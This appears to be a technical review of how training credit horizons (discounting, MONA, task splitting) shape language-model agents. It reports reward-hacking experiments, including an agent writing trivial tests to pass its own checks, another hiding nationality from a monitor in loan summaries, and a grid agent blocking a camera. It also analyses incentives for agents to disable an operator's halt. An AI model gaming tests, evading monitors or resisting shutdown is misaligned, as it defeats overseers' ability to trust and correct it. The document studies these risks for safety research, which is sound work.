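Discounting reduces later reward by the same proportion whether an extra turn wastes time or prevents a mistake. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, and spending one more turn checking the work would raise the chance of success from 70 to 73 per cent. If each extra turn reduces the reward by 5 per cent, the checked version is worth 0.95 × 0.73, or about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the unchecked version, so training favors skipping the check. Discounting also discourages the agent from spending a turn waiting for a person's approval.

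The effect was easy to see in groups where all eight runs succeeded, because their total scores were equal and only the turn-by-turn credit distinguished them. At γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest average credit in 92 to 94 per cent of these groups, depending on model size. When the team recalculated the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5 and 16 per cent. After training with the discount, runs were on average 9 per cent shorter than GRPO's for the smallest model and 20 per cent shorter for the middle one. After training without the discount, they were about as long as GRPO's.

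The team divided the test tasks by how often GRPO had solved them:

| Model and task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
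| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

With discounting, runs became shorter at every level of difficulty, but success fell most on medium and hard tasks. The middle model solved about half as many hard tasks with discounting as without it. Ma and colleagues describe success on easy tasks as almost unchanged, which fits the smaller model's results, but the 9-billion-parameter model's success on those tasks fell by 6.6 points.

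A preference for shorter successes explains at most part of the loss, because discounting also did harm in groups that contained failures. When the team discounted credit only in groups where every attempt succeeded, the middle model scored 73.6 per cent, roughly halfway between its scores in the two main settings. When they switched off turn-by-turn credit in those groups and discounted it everywhere else, the model scored 68.9 per cent, little better than with full discounting.

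The algorithm adds the turn-by-turn credit to an advantage for the whole run, and the team never discounted that advantage. The two parts therefore favor somewhat different behaviour when γ is below 1, which may explain some of the damage. The undiscounted advantage also kept the credit horizon at the full run in every version. Even at γ = 0.95, an early action that made a distant success possible would have received the run's advantage in full.

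### Where a steep discount helped

Baronio and colleagues got their best results with γ = 0.4, an effective horizon of less than two turns. Their model writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, and improves them over several turns. After each attempt, it receives feedback on whether the kernel worked and how fast it ran. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version, so a correct kernel that runs at the standard speed scores 1.3.

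The team first tried crediting each turn with the score of its own kernel. This gave the model no reason to write a poor kernel that would lead to a good one later. They also tried giving every turn the best score in the run, which ignored what each turn had contributed. Their final method credits each turn with its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns.

Suppose a model first writes a kernel that fails, then a correct one that runs at half the standard speed, and finally one that runs at 1.2 times the standard speed. These kernels score 0, 0.8 and 1.5.

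| Kernel | Own score | Return at γ = 0.4 | Return at γ = 0.8 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Correct but slow | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Correct and fast | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At γ = 0.4, the failed kernel gets some credit for the attempts that followed, but less than the working kernels get. At γ = 0.8, it gets more credit than the fast kernel because two scored attempts came after it.

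*Kevin* differs from AppWorld mainly in what each turn produces. In AppWorld, reading an alarm list is useful only because of what the agent does next, so a steep discount removes most of the credit for reading it. Each turn in *Kevin* produces a complete, usable kernel, and its score immediately reflects most of its value. The final training runs also gave the model four turns per task. Finishing early could not increase its reward, and an extra turn would have added another score rather than delaying the only large one, so discounting did not penalize longer episodes.

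The trained model wrote at least one correct kernel for 82 per cent of test tasks, up from 56 per cent before training, when it had 16 parallel attempts of eight turns each. A version trained on single turns also reached 82 per cent, but its best kernels averaged 0.85 times the standard speed, against 1.10 for the multi-turn version. The team compared only discount factors of γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, so the results do not show that a steep discount works better than no discount. When they credited each turn with the best later score instead of the sum, γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns.

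### Can group-based training use a discount?

Ma and colleagues overstate two papers when they cite them as arguing that a γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training on multi-turn tasks. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for agents, point out that GRPO usually treats a whole run as a single action, which leaves no separate steps to discount and makes γ effectively 1. They consider this a drawback because the agent loses an incentive to solve problems quickly and gets no credit for individual turns. Developers who use GRPO often tune the maximum number of turns instead to make their agents efficient.

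Liu and colleagues avoid the restriction by using REINFORCE with a separate return for each turn, which they compare with the returns of all the other turns in the batch. They tested discounting on a game in which the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range with each guess, which takes about 5.6 guesses. With a smaller γ, the agent used fewer turns and moved toward that strategy.

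The length tax helps in this game because the fastest strategy succeeds as reliably as a slower one. On AppWorld, however, the shortest successful run may have skipped a check that the agent needs on a harder task. The tax favors fewer turns in both cases, so whether it improves the agent depends on whether the turns it removes were useful.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found that a γ below 1 hurt performance, but they used PPO with a critic, not a group-based method. They tuned the settings by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a short text game. In the two listed configurations that differ only in γ, the model won 78 per cent of 100 test games at γ = 1 and 66 per cent at γ = 0.99. A 12-point gap over 100 games is suggestive but not conclusive. They also discounted per token, so later reward faded faster than it would with the same γ applied per turn. If a command such as "take type J keycard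 from case" takes about ten tokens, 0.99 per token is roughly 0.9 per turn.

Group-based methods can use a discount if they calculate a separate return for each turn. GiGPO does so by default, with γ = 0.95, although Ma and colleagues note that its developers did not test that choice. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, also compare returns across a group and chose γ = 0.9 for a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. Their average scores on two tests were:

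| γ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.4 |
| 0.7 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 | 46.2 |

This is weak support for discounting. The model had at most three turns, so γ = 0.9 never reduced a reward by more than 19 per cent, and the scores differ by less than two points. The comparison may also have changed more than the discount, because the scores at γ = 1 are identical to those the team reports for a version that also lacked partial credit for failed runs. Adding the discount to that version, but not the partial credit, lowered its average from 46.2 to 45.3.

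The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a research agent mainly with REINFORCE and discounted the reward. According to *Kimi Researcher*, each step of a correct run receives the final reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step that remains, "to promote efficiency". Early steps therefore receive less reward in a longer run, and the company uses this deliberately to get correct answers in fewer steps.

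## Training one step at a time with an overseer's foresight

Discounting makes later reward count for less. A developer can also stop later reward from counting at all by training each action only on the reward for that action. On its own, this would ruin a coding agent, because useful steps such as running the broken script in the prime-number task would earn no credit.

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*) as a way around this problem. It keeps the one-step horizon but adds a second reward for how useful the action looks to an overseer. The overseer can be a person or another model and can think as far ahead as the task requires, but must not base the judgment on what the action actually led to.

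The method targets multi-step *reward hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, as when an agent covers a camera and then does what the camera would have caught. Developers usually deal with hacks by noticing them and correcting the reward, but Farquhar and colleagues want a method that works even when nobody notices the hack.

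### Earlier proposals

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described *approval-directed* agents. Such an agent picks the action its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration, rather than the one that best serves a goal of its own. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, uses "time-limited myopic" for agents that give later time steps no weight. Its main example is an agent that imitates a person and would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

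Process supervision, another closely related method, rewards an agent for individual steps as well as results. David Lindner, one of the lead researchers on MONA, said on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025, episode 43) that some people once used the term for the idea behind MONA. It now usually means giving feedback on each step while still training on the sum of the rewards, as Ma and colleagues did with their progress rewards.

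### Two objectives

Ordinary training favors the action with the highest expected return:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA favors the action with the highest value of

rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Take turn 3 of the prime-number run, with invented approval scores. Running the script earns no immediate reward, but an overseer who sees an untested script might give 0.8 for running it and 0.2 for submitting it as it is. Training then favors running it. Whether the final patch passes makes no difference to the credit for turn 3.

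With a policy-gradient algorithm, training one step at a time takes only a small change to the software. The software collects whole runs as usual, cuts each one into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and then makes the normal update. The agent still sees what it has done so far and can still work through a long task, but each action is credited only with the reward and approval for its own step.

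Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how capable such an agent could be, assuming that training always finds the best action. If the approval for an action equals the reward that an optimal agent would go on to collect, MONA produces an optimal agent. If the approval equals the reward that some expert would go on to collect, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, if an expert would have a 60 per cent chance of passing after their own preferred edit but a 75 per cent chance after one they would not have thought of, the agent learns to make the second edit.

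But both results measure success by the task's own reward. If the best way to earn that reward is a hack, an overseer whose approval perfectly predicts the reward will favor the hack. So the method's safety depends on the overseer judging something other than the eventual score.

### What each agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem in *MONA* uses a definition from research on causal incentives. An agent has a *control incentive* over some part of the world if it could score higher by setting that part directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the decision.

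Under ordinary training, an action changes the current state, which changes the next one, and so on to the end of the run. Each state affects a reward, and training credits the action with all of those rewards. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

MONA credits an action for the immediate reward and approval that result from its effect on the current state. The action still affects later rewards, but MONA does not credit it for them, so the agent has no incentive to control those rewards or the states that produce them.

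The agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current step by any means, including misleading the overseer. The theorem covers only what training rewards, and a model could have learned to make long plans before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not guarantee an agent free of multi-step hacks.

### Looking M steps ahead

Developers can choose something between the two objectives. *M-step myopia* credits an action with the task rewards from M steps, starting with its own, and then adds the overseer's approval of the position reached:

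rᴵₜ + γrᴵₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rᴵₜ₊ᴹ₋₁ + approval

This is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary training when M covers the whole run. Unlike a discount factor, M sets a hard limit.

Rewards beyond the limit can still influence the agent indirectly. At M = 5, turn 10 is credited with rewards up to turn 14. But rewards up to turn 18 shape what the agent learns to do at turn 14, which affects the reward credited to turn 10. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting dynamics hard to predict, though probably more benign than those of training on the whole run.

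Looking further ahead can sometimes earn an agent less reward. In one example with two paths, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce those totals. The one-step agent would choose the first path because 1 is more than −1. The two-step agent would choose the second because its first two rewards add up to 9, rather than −9, and would then lose 100 points on the third step.

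### Writing tests that are easy to pass

The team tested MONA in three settings built to make multi-step hacks possible. Two of them used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

In the first setting, the model reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A frozen copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness but is not asked to check whether they cover the problem. The model then writes a solution and is rewarded for how many of its own tests the solution passes, with a small deduction for length. This setting represents jobs in which people must rely on an agent to help measure its own work. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems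 to improve.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a solution that passed all ten by returning its input unchanged. This solution was also eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which was worth 0.016 points under the length deduction. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward used in training but did much better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

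Filan asked why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave slightly higher marks to more thorough tests, even though its instructions did not mention thoroughness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the extra reward for easy tests, but the higher marks for thoroughness and the model's existing habits presumably led to good tests. Lindner thinks favoring thorough tests is realistic, because a human overseer who could not fully judge the tests would still find ten identical ones odd.

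### Loan decisions and a monitor that missed the signal

In the second setting, the model summarises a made-up loan application and then decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

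The ordinary agent scored well above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. Its summaries conveyed nationality in a form the monitor did not detect. The team confirmed this by changing only the stated nationality in each application, which made the agent's score fall sharply. The MONA agent reached roughly the 0.4 limit, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

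The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the ordinary agent still kept nationality out of the open text. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

The researchers also tested whether the hack really took two steps by having a frozen model make decisions from the ordinary agent's summaries. Early in training, the frozen model did about as well as the agent, so the summaries were exploiting habits that any copy of the model had. Later the agent did much better, because it had learned to read its own summaries as well as write them.

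### Blocking the camera

The third setting is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects it there. The agent can hack this by first blocking the camera's view with a box, which lets it put both boxes in the hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the hack takes 16, for example, the totals are 0.94 and 1.84. But the hack scores higher only if the agent looks far enough ahead to count the reward for the second box.

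Here the team could vary the horizon from one step to the full fifty. For approval, they used the value that a well-behaved agent would place on each position. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When the researchers made the approval noisier, the one-step agent often failed to finish the task, but an agent with a somewhat longer horizon finished it without hacking. When they required two or three boxes to block the camera, they could extend the horizon further before the hack appeared.

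The team also trained neural networks with PPO in this grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes exact rates from the team's released data. Ordinary PPO ended up hacking in 91.5 per cent of episodes and doing the intended task in 7.7 per cent, while MONA hacked in none and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent. The DeepMind team also started from an agent that always hacked, and MONA trained the hack out of it. This shows that MONA can do more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

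The three settings support the central claim, but the researchers designed each one to make a hack easy to learn and easy to see. Two of them last only two steps, and the third is a toy environment. They show that the credit horizon can decide whether an agent learns a hack, but give little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary agent training.

### When approval depends on results

Reward hacking can return if the overseer's approval is based on how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen model, letting it make the decision, and using the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without any mention of it. Although training no longer rewarded the agent for cooperating with its later self, it rewarded cooperating with the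 frozen model.

The same risk applies to methods like that of Li and colleagues, which play out runs from a shared starting point. Using the resulting scores as approval would bring back the incentives that MONA is meant to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options on a scale, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Level | How the overseer arrives at approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
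| 1 | Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task personally | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| 2 | Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | The overseer may misjudge the plan |
| 3 | Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack causes it |
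| 4 | Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the score | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5 | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| 6 | Lets the agent finish the real task and uses the final reward | The method is now ordinary training |

They expect level 2 to be the right choice in many cases and used it for their main experiments. The frozen model is an example of level 4.

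Filan points out that knowing a little more can make an overseer worse, if the overseer can then tell that a plan will produce good numbers but not how. An overseer who foresees neither the high score nor the hack has no reason to approve of the first step, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Partial foresight like this could occur if an agent proposed to hand part of the job to another program or a company, with instructions to hit a target. Lindner thinks this case is less likely than the other two, but agrees it could arise with a prediction market. He says the team has no general answer for how to choose the approval signal.

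### What this implies for interruption

Farquhar and colleagues mention shutdown only in passing, noting that developers can correct a faulty agent only if they can turn it off and that some agents might resist. They did not design MONA to make agents easier to stop, and they did not test shutdown. But the theorem applies to the earlier example of an agent that can disable a halt at turn 30 and finish its patch at turn 60. Under MONA, the finished patch does not count toward the reward for turn 30, so what the agent learns to do at that turn depends on the overseer.

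Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing the tests if it disables the halt and no chance if it accepts the halt. The approval scores in the third row are invented.

| What counts toward turn 30 | Disabling the halt | Accepting the halt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later reward, γ = 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Only the reward at turn 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval for what the operator would want | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
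| Approval for the predicted chance of finishing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

An overseer that scores each action by whether it will help finish the task restores the full incentive to evade a halt, even at level 2 of the scale and without seeing a result. A developer could easily make this mistake by telling a model to score each action by how much progress it makes, because disabling a process that is about to end the run does make progress in that sense. The overseer has to recognize that the halt comes from a person and give evading it a lower score for that reason.

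With such an overseer, MONA has some advantages over the earlier ways of treating halted runs. The overseer's approval can train the agent to comply with stop requests, whereas masking at best teaches it nothing about them. A halt at turn 40 also doesn't change the credit for the first 39 turns, because the overseer judged each of them without waiting for the result, so the developer does not have to decide whether the unfinished run counts as a failure. Waiting for permission reduces the agent's reward under discounting, but it need not do so here, because the reward for a turn spent asking a person depends on how valuable the overseer thinks the question was.

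These advantages weaken when steps are long. Lindner describes letting an agent work for an hour before the overseer judges its approach. If an operator tries to stop the agent after twenty minutes, it will have more work to show at the end of the hour if it evades the request. The theorem doesn't rule out this incentive, because the work affects approval for the current step. To counter it, the overseer would have to notice the evasion and give a lower approval score.

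MONA might also encourage long-term aims that give an agent a reason to avoid interruption. Carlsmith sees this risk even in short episodes if they are designed to produce long-term planning. MONA removes the direct reward for protecting a later payoff, but a model might still come to care about the projects that its overseer keeps approving.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known objections in 2020, before MONA existed. One is that judging actions in advance is much harder than judging results. If an agent sends an email, in ordinary training it can be scored after the reply arrives, but a myopic overseer has to judge it immediately. To train an agent this way on a demanding job, the overseer would need to foresee most of what makes an action work.

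Ngo also argued that the shorter horizon need not change what the agent learns. Write A(s, a) for the approval of action a in state s. An ordinary agent would have the same best choices if its reward at each step were

A(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state)

The later terms cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping. Suppose the approval now is 0.8, the best approval at the next and final turn is 0.9, and γ = 1. The first reward is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the second is 0.9, so they add up to 0.8, the current approval. So if planning ahead helps an ordinary agent choose well, it can also help a myopically trained agent predict what its overseer will approve of.

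This equivalence no longer holds if the agent can influence its own feedback. An agent that tampers with the scoring at turn 10 to get a high score at turn 50 benefits under ordinary training but not under MONA. Ngo accepted this, but doubted that an agent would find a way into its training software by chance. The agent in the test-writing experiment had an easier route, because the developer had asked it to write part of its own evaluation. Developers who let agents write tests or keep their own progress notes may give them similar opportunities.

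Ngo's remaining argument is that the AI could manipulate the overseer. Filan describes an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the AI plans to fill the book with persuasive propaganda for AI, an overseer who imagines it in enough detail may be persuaded and approve the paragraph. An overseer who imagines the book too vaguely to be persuaded may also be unable to train a good novelist.

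Lindner agrees that such a policy could receive the highest possible approval, but replies that training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to receive more approval than the alternatives at that moment. The first clumsy steps toward a manipulative plan will usually look odd to the overseer, so training is unlikely to produce such a plan from an ordinary starting point. This argument is plausible for a model that doesn't already plan to manipulate its overseer, but less reassuring about one that does. Defenders of approval also say that small mistakes in approval tend to do less damage than small mistakes in a reward for results, which a capable agent can exploit over a whole run.

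Ngo's point about the drawbacks has held up better than the doubts about the benefits. The experiments show that two agents with the same feedback can learn very different behaviour depending on how far back training assigns credit to earlier actions. They leave open whether an overseer can foresee enough to train a strong agent on a hard, open-ended job.

### Hacks within one step, and good moves nobody foresees

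MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output. The length deduction removed the incentive to do this. A chatbot that flatters its user is also hacking in one step. Lindner expects multi-step hacks to be more serious and harder to fix, because more steps give an agent more ways to mislead people and take it further from situations they understand. Shorter steps leave less room for single-step hacks but require the overseer to make more judgments.

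The method will also miss some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is too pessimistic, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests using a good amateur's judgment as approval and measuring how far beyond that level a Go program could get. Lindner liked the idea but said DeepMind was unlikely to do it.

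Lindner is hopeful because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have produced. He says he can judge research proposals far better than he can invent them, so an agent trained on such judgments might become a better researcher than he is. He does not claim it would match the best that ordinary training could achieve with a well-specified reward.

### Whether to use it yet

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems. They thought developers could still detect hacks and correct the reward before anything serious happened, and that better monitoring should come first. They expected this to change as agents grew more capable, and made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable. Lindner notes that developers already do something close to MONA when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of single responses.

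Multi-step hacks have since appeared in long software tasks that nobody designed to produce them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of jobs that take agents many hours, recorded several attempts to cheat of more than 30 or 40 steps. At least one agent tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks that the team audited. The attempts used between 5 and 45 per cent as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None of these exploits earned any reward, so the advice to detect and patch still worked on that benchmark, even though the attempts had become longer and more elaborate.

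Evidence on MONA itself has grown more slowly. The DeepMind team had also built a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried colluding under ordinary training but never settled on it, so the comparison was inconclusive. In mid-2025 Lindner said he most wanted a realistic test, such as training the best possible agent for a real task and then finding the best way to apply MONA to it.

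Heath's follow-up uses the same camera grid but replaces the ideal approval with something closer to what developers would have. Two simple classifiers learn from examples to predict whether an action belongs to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the approval is the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, and longer training could have made it either more competent or more likely to hack.

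## Splitting a long task into separately rewarded pieces

MONA shortens the credit horizon within a run. A developer can also divide a long job into short ones and reward an agent for each as a separate task. This usually requires a planner that assigns the pieces, workers that complete them, and written summaries that pass information from one piece to the next.

### Supervising the process

The research organisation Ought made an early case for this approach. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of supervising a system. Supervising outcomes means adjusting every part of the system to improve the final result, while supervising process means judging each part by whether it is a sensible way to do its share of the work.

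Ought's main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The separate steps are clarifying the question, searching for papers, checking whether each study covers similar people, checking whether it is a randomised trial, and writing up the answer. People can judge every step without waiting to see whether the supplements helped. Ought suggested that the system could also do the splitting, since dividing up a task is itself a short task that people can judge.

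Ought expected the method to work on problems such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can measure the outcome for years, and to leave no final measure for the system to game. But it warned that developers would face strong pressure to abandon the method, because training all the parts together on the final score almost always raises that score. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that made them easy to check. For instance, a part meant to extract relevant passages might start extracting whichever passages lead to highly rated answers.

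### A worker rewarded for its own piece

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text-based household and science tasks. A planner reads the instructions and the list of finished subtasks, then names the next subtask. A worker takes one action at a time, seeing only the subtask, the latest observation and a short progress note that the model updates after each action. When the subtask ends, the note goes to the planner and the next subtask starts with a blank one.

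The worker receives a reward of 1 for the action that completes its subtask and 0 for every other action, so its credit horizon ends with the subtask. The planner receives whatever reward the environment gives during each subtask. A critic passes credit back from later subtasks, so the planner's credit horizon covers the whole task.

One of these models completed 97 per cent of unfamiliar household tasks, against 77 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison. The splitting and the notes probably account for most of the improvement, because the models already beat the earlier methods after learning only to imitate demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. It is also much easier to tell whether an agent has picked up a mug than whether an hour of programming has gone well.

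### An orchestrator with frozen subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on a large open model, describes a planner called an orchestrator. At each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates subagents and gives each a subtask. The subagents work in parallel, and the orchestrator continues once they report back.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports like any other reply from the environment. The orchestrator's reward was

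a × (reward for creating subagents) + b × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The team included the first term because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do all the work itself. That term alone would have encouraged the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the team also rewarded finished subtasks. Over the course of training, they reduced a and b to zero, leaving only the reward for the final result.

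The orchestrator's credit horizon therefore covers the whole job, while the subagents receive no reward at this stage. The team froze the subagents because whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show how well each of them did.

These jobs can involve up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Kimi's announcement of the model. The team limited runs by *critical steps*, which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the group adds 40. On broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0 per cent, against 72.8 for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no other industrial system whose developer had disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It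 adds that Moonshot's public materials are not detailed enough to reproduce the training.

### The same final reward for every branch

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, use one model both to plan and to carry out subtasks. The model plans in its main thread and opens a branch for each subtask, such as finding the file that contains a bug. It then returns a short message to the main thread, and the software removes the branch's intermediate steps from the model's context. In one search, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

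Every token the model writes, in the main thread or in a branch, is rewarded with the run's final result, 0 or 1. A branch loses 0.2 if another model judges that it strayed outside its subtask, and most of the main thread loses 1 if the thread takes up more than half the context limit. The total cannot go below 0.

Suppose four of eight runs pass, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. In a passing run, a branch that kept to its subtask gets an advantage of +1, and one that strayed gets +0.6. In a failing run, both kinds of branch get −1. A branch's advantage therefore depends much more on the final result than on how well it kept to its subtask.

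The penalties still made a large difference. On software repair tasks, 47 per cent of branches kept to their subtask before reinforcement learning. Training on the final result alone lowered this to 42 per cent, while adding the penalties raised it to 75 per cent. The small fall fits Ought's warning, although the figure barely changed on search questions, from 77 to 76 per cent.

The full method solved 58.0 per cent of the repair tasks and 62.0 per cent of 150 search questions. An agent trained without branches, which could keep ten times as much text in its context, solved 57.4 per cent of the repair tasks and 54.0 per cent of the search questions. Splitting the work did not hurt performance or shorten the credit horizon.

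### Where the long horizon goes

If a developer trains the planner on the final result, splitting moves the long horizon to the planner rather than removing it. Splitting may even make learning over a long horizon easier. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on planning in text environments, explains that subtasks effectively shorten the decision horizon. They reduce the number of decisions, but not the time those decisions cover. Suppose a job has ten pieces of 64 turns each. With γ = 0.95 per planning decision, the first of the ten decisions still receives 63 per cent of the final reward, whereas with the same discount per turn, the first of the 640 turns receives practically nothing.

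Summaries can also be trained on the outcome of the whole task, as they are when Cursor gives them the final reward. Training then favors omitting anything that hinders the final result. If an operator bans the use of a database in piece 3, and using it in piece 8 would help the job pass, a summary that omits the ban will tend to score higher. To avoid this, the developer would have to score each summary separately for accuracy, including whether it passes on people's instructions.

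Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tried a compromise. A judge model labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. It sees the assignment, the evidence the subagent found and the correct answer to the question, but not whether the run succeeded. Helpful reports never receive a negative advantage and harmful ones never receive a positive one. Neutral reports keep the sign of the run's advantage. The team compared this with other ways of training on a set of difficult search questions:

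| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 403 |
| Only the planner trained | 70.4% | 422 |
| Everyone credited with the final result | 71.0% | 323 |
| Credit filtered by the judge | 73.5% | 244 |

The filter raised accuracy by only one point over the starting model, but it cut the number of critical steps by about 40 per cent. It does not give workers a short horizon, because any credit they receive still comes from the final result. The judge can withhold rewards and penalties from reports that don't deserve them, but a helpful report in a failed run earns no credit.

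Another problem arises when one model fills every role, as in the systems of Zhen, Sun and Wu and their colleagues. What the model learns as a planner, with credit from the whole job, may affect how it behaves as a worker. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains separate models for the main agent and the subagents, but calculates the subagents' rewards from the main agent's. To keep the long horizon from influencing the workers, a developer would have to separate both the models and the rewards.

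### Ten one-hour pieces

As an example with invented numbers, consider a job of ten one-hour pieces, with a planner and a new worker for each piece. Halfway through piece 4, an operator halts the worker. Without the halt, the worker would have had a 90 per cent chance of completing its piece, and the whole job a 60 per cent chance of passing its final test. Completing the piece or passing the final test earns a reward of 1, a halted piece earns 0, and γ is 1. If the operator abandons the job, it fails. If another worker takes over piece 4, the job still has a 55 per cent chance of passing.

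| Who receives credit | Worker's loss, job abandoned | Worker's loss, piece reassigned | Planner's loss, job abandoned | Planner's loss, piece reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece scored alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Every piece credited with the final result | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Only the planner credited with the final result | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

When each piece is scored alone, the halted worker loses a reward it would probably have received half an hour later. It has no incentive to protect pieces 5 to 10, or to avoid a halt once its own piece is done. The planner loses no reward, assuming an overseer scores each planning decision when the planner makes it and doesn't credit that decision for later results.

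The developer can remove the worker's loss of 0.9 by masking every piece in which an operator asked the worker to stop. This discards at most an hour of work, whereas masking an unsplit ten-hour run could discard all ten hours.

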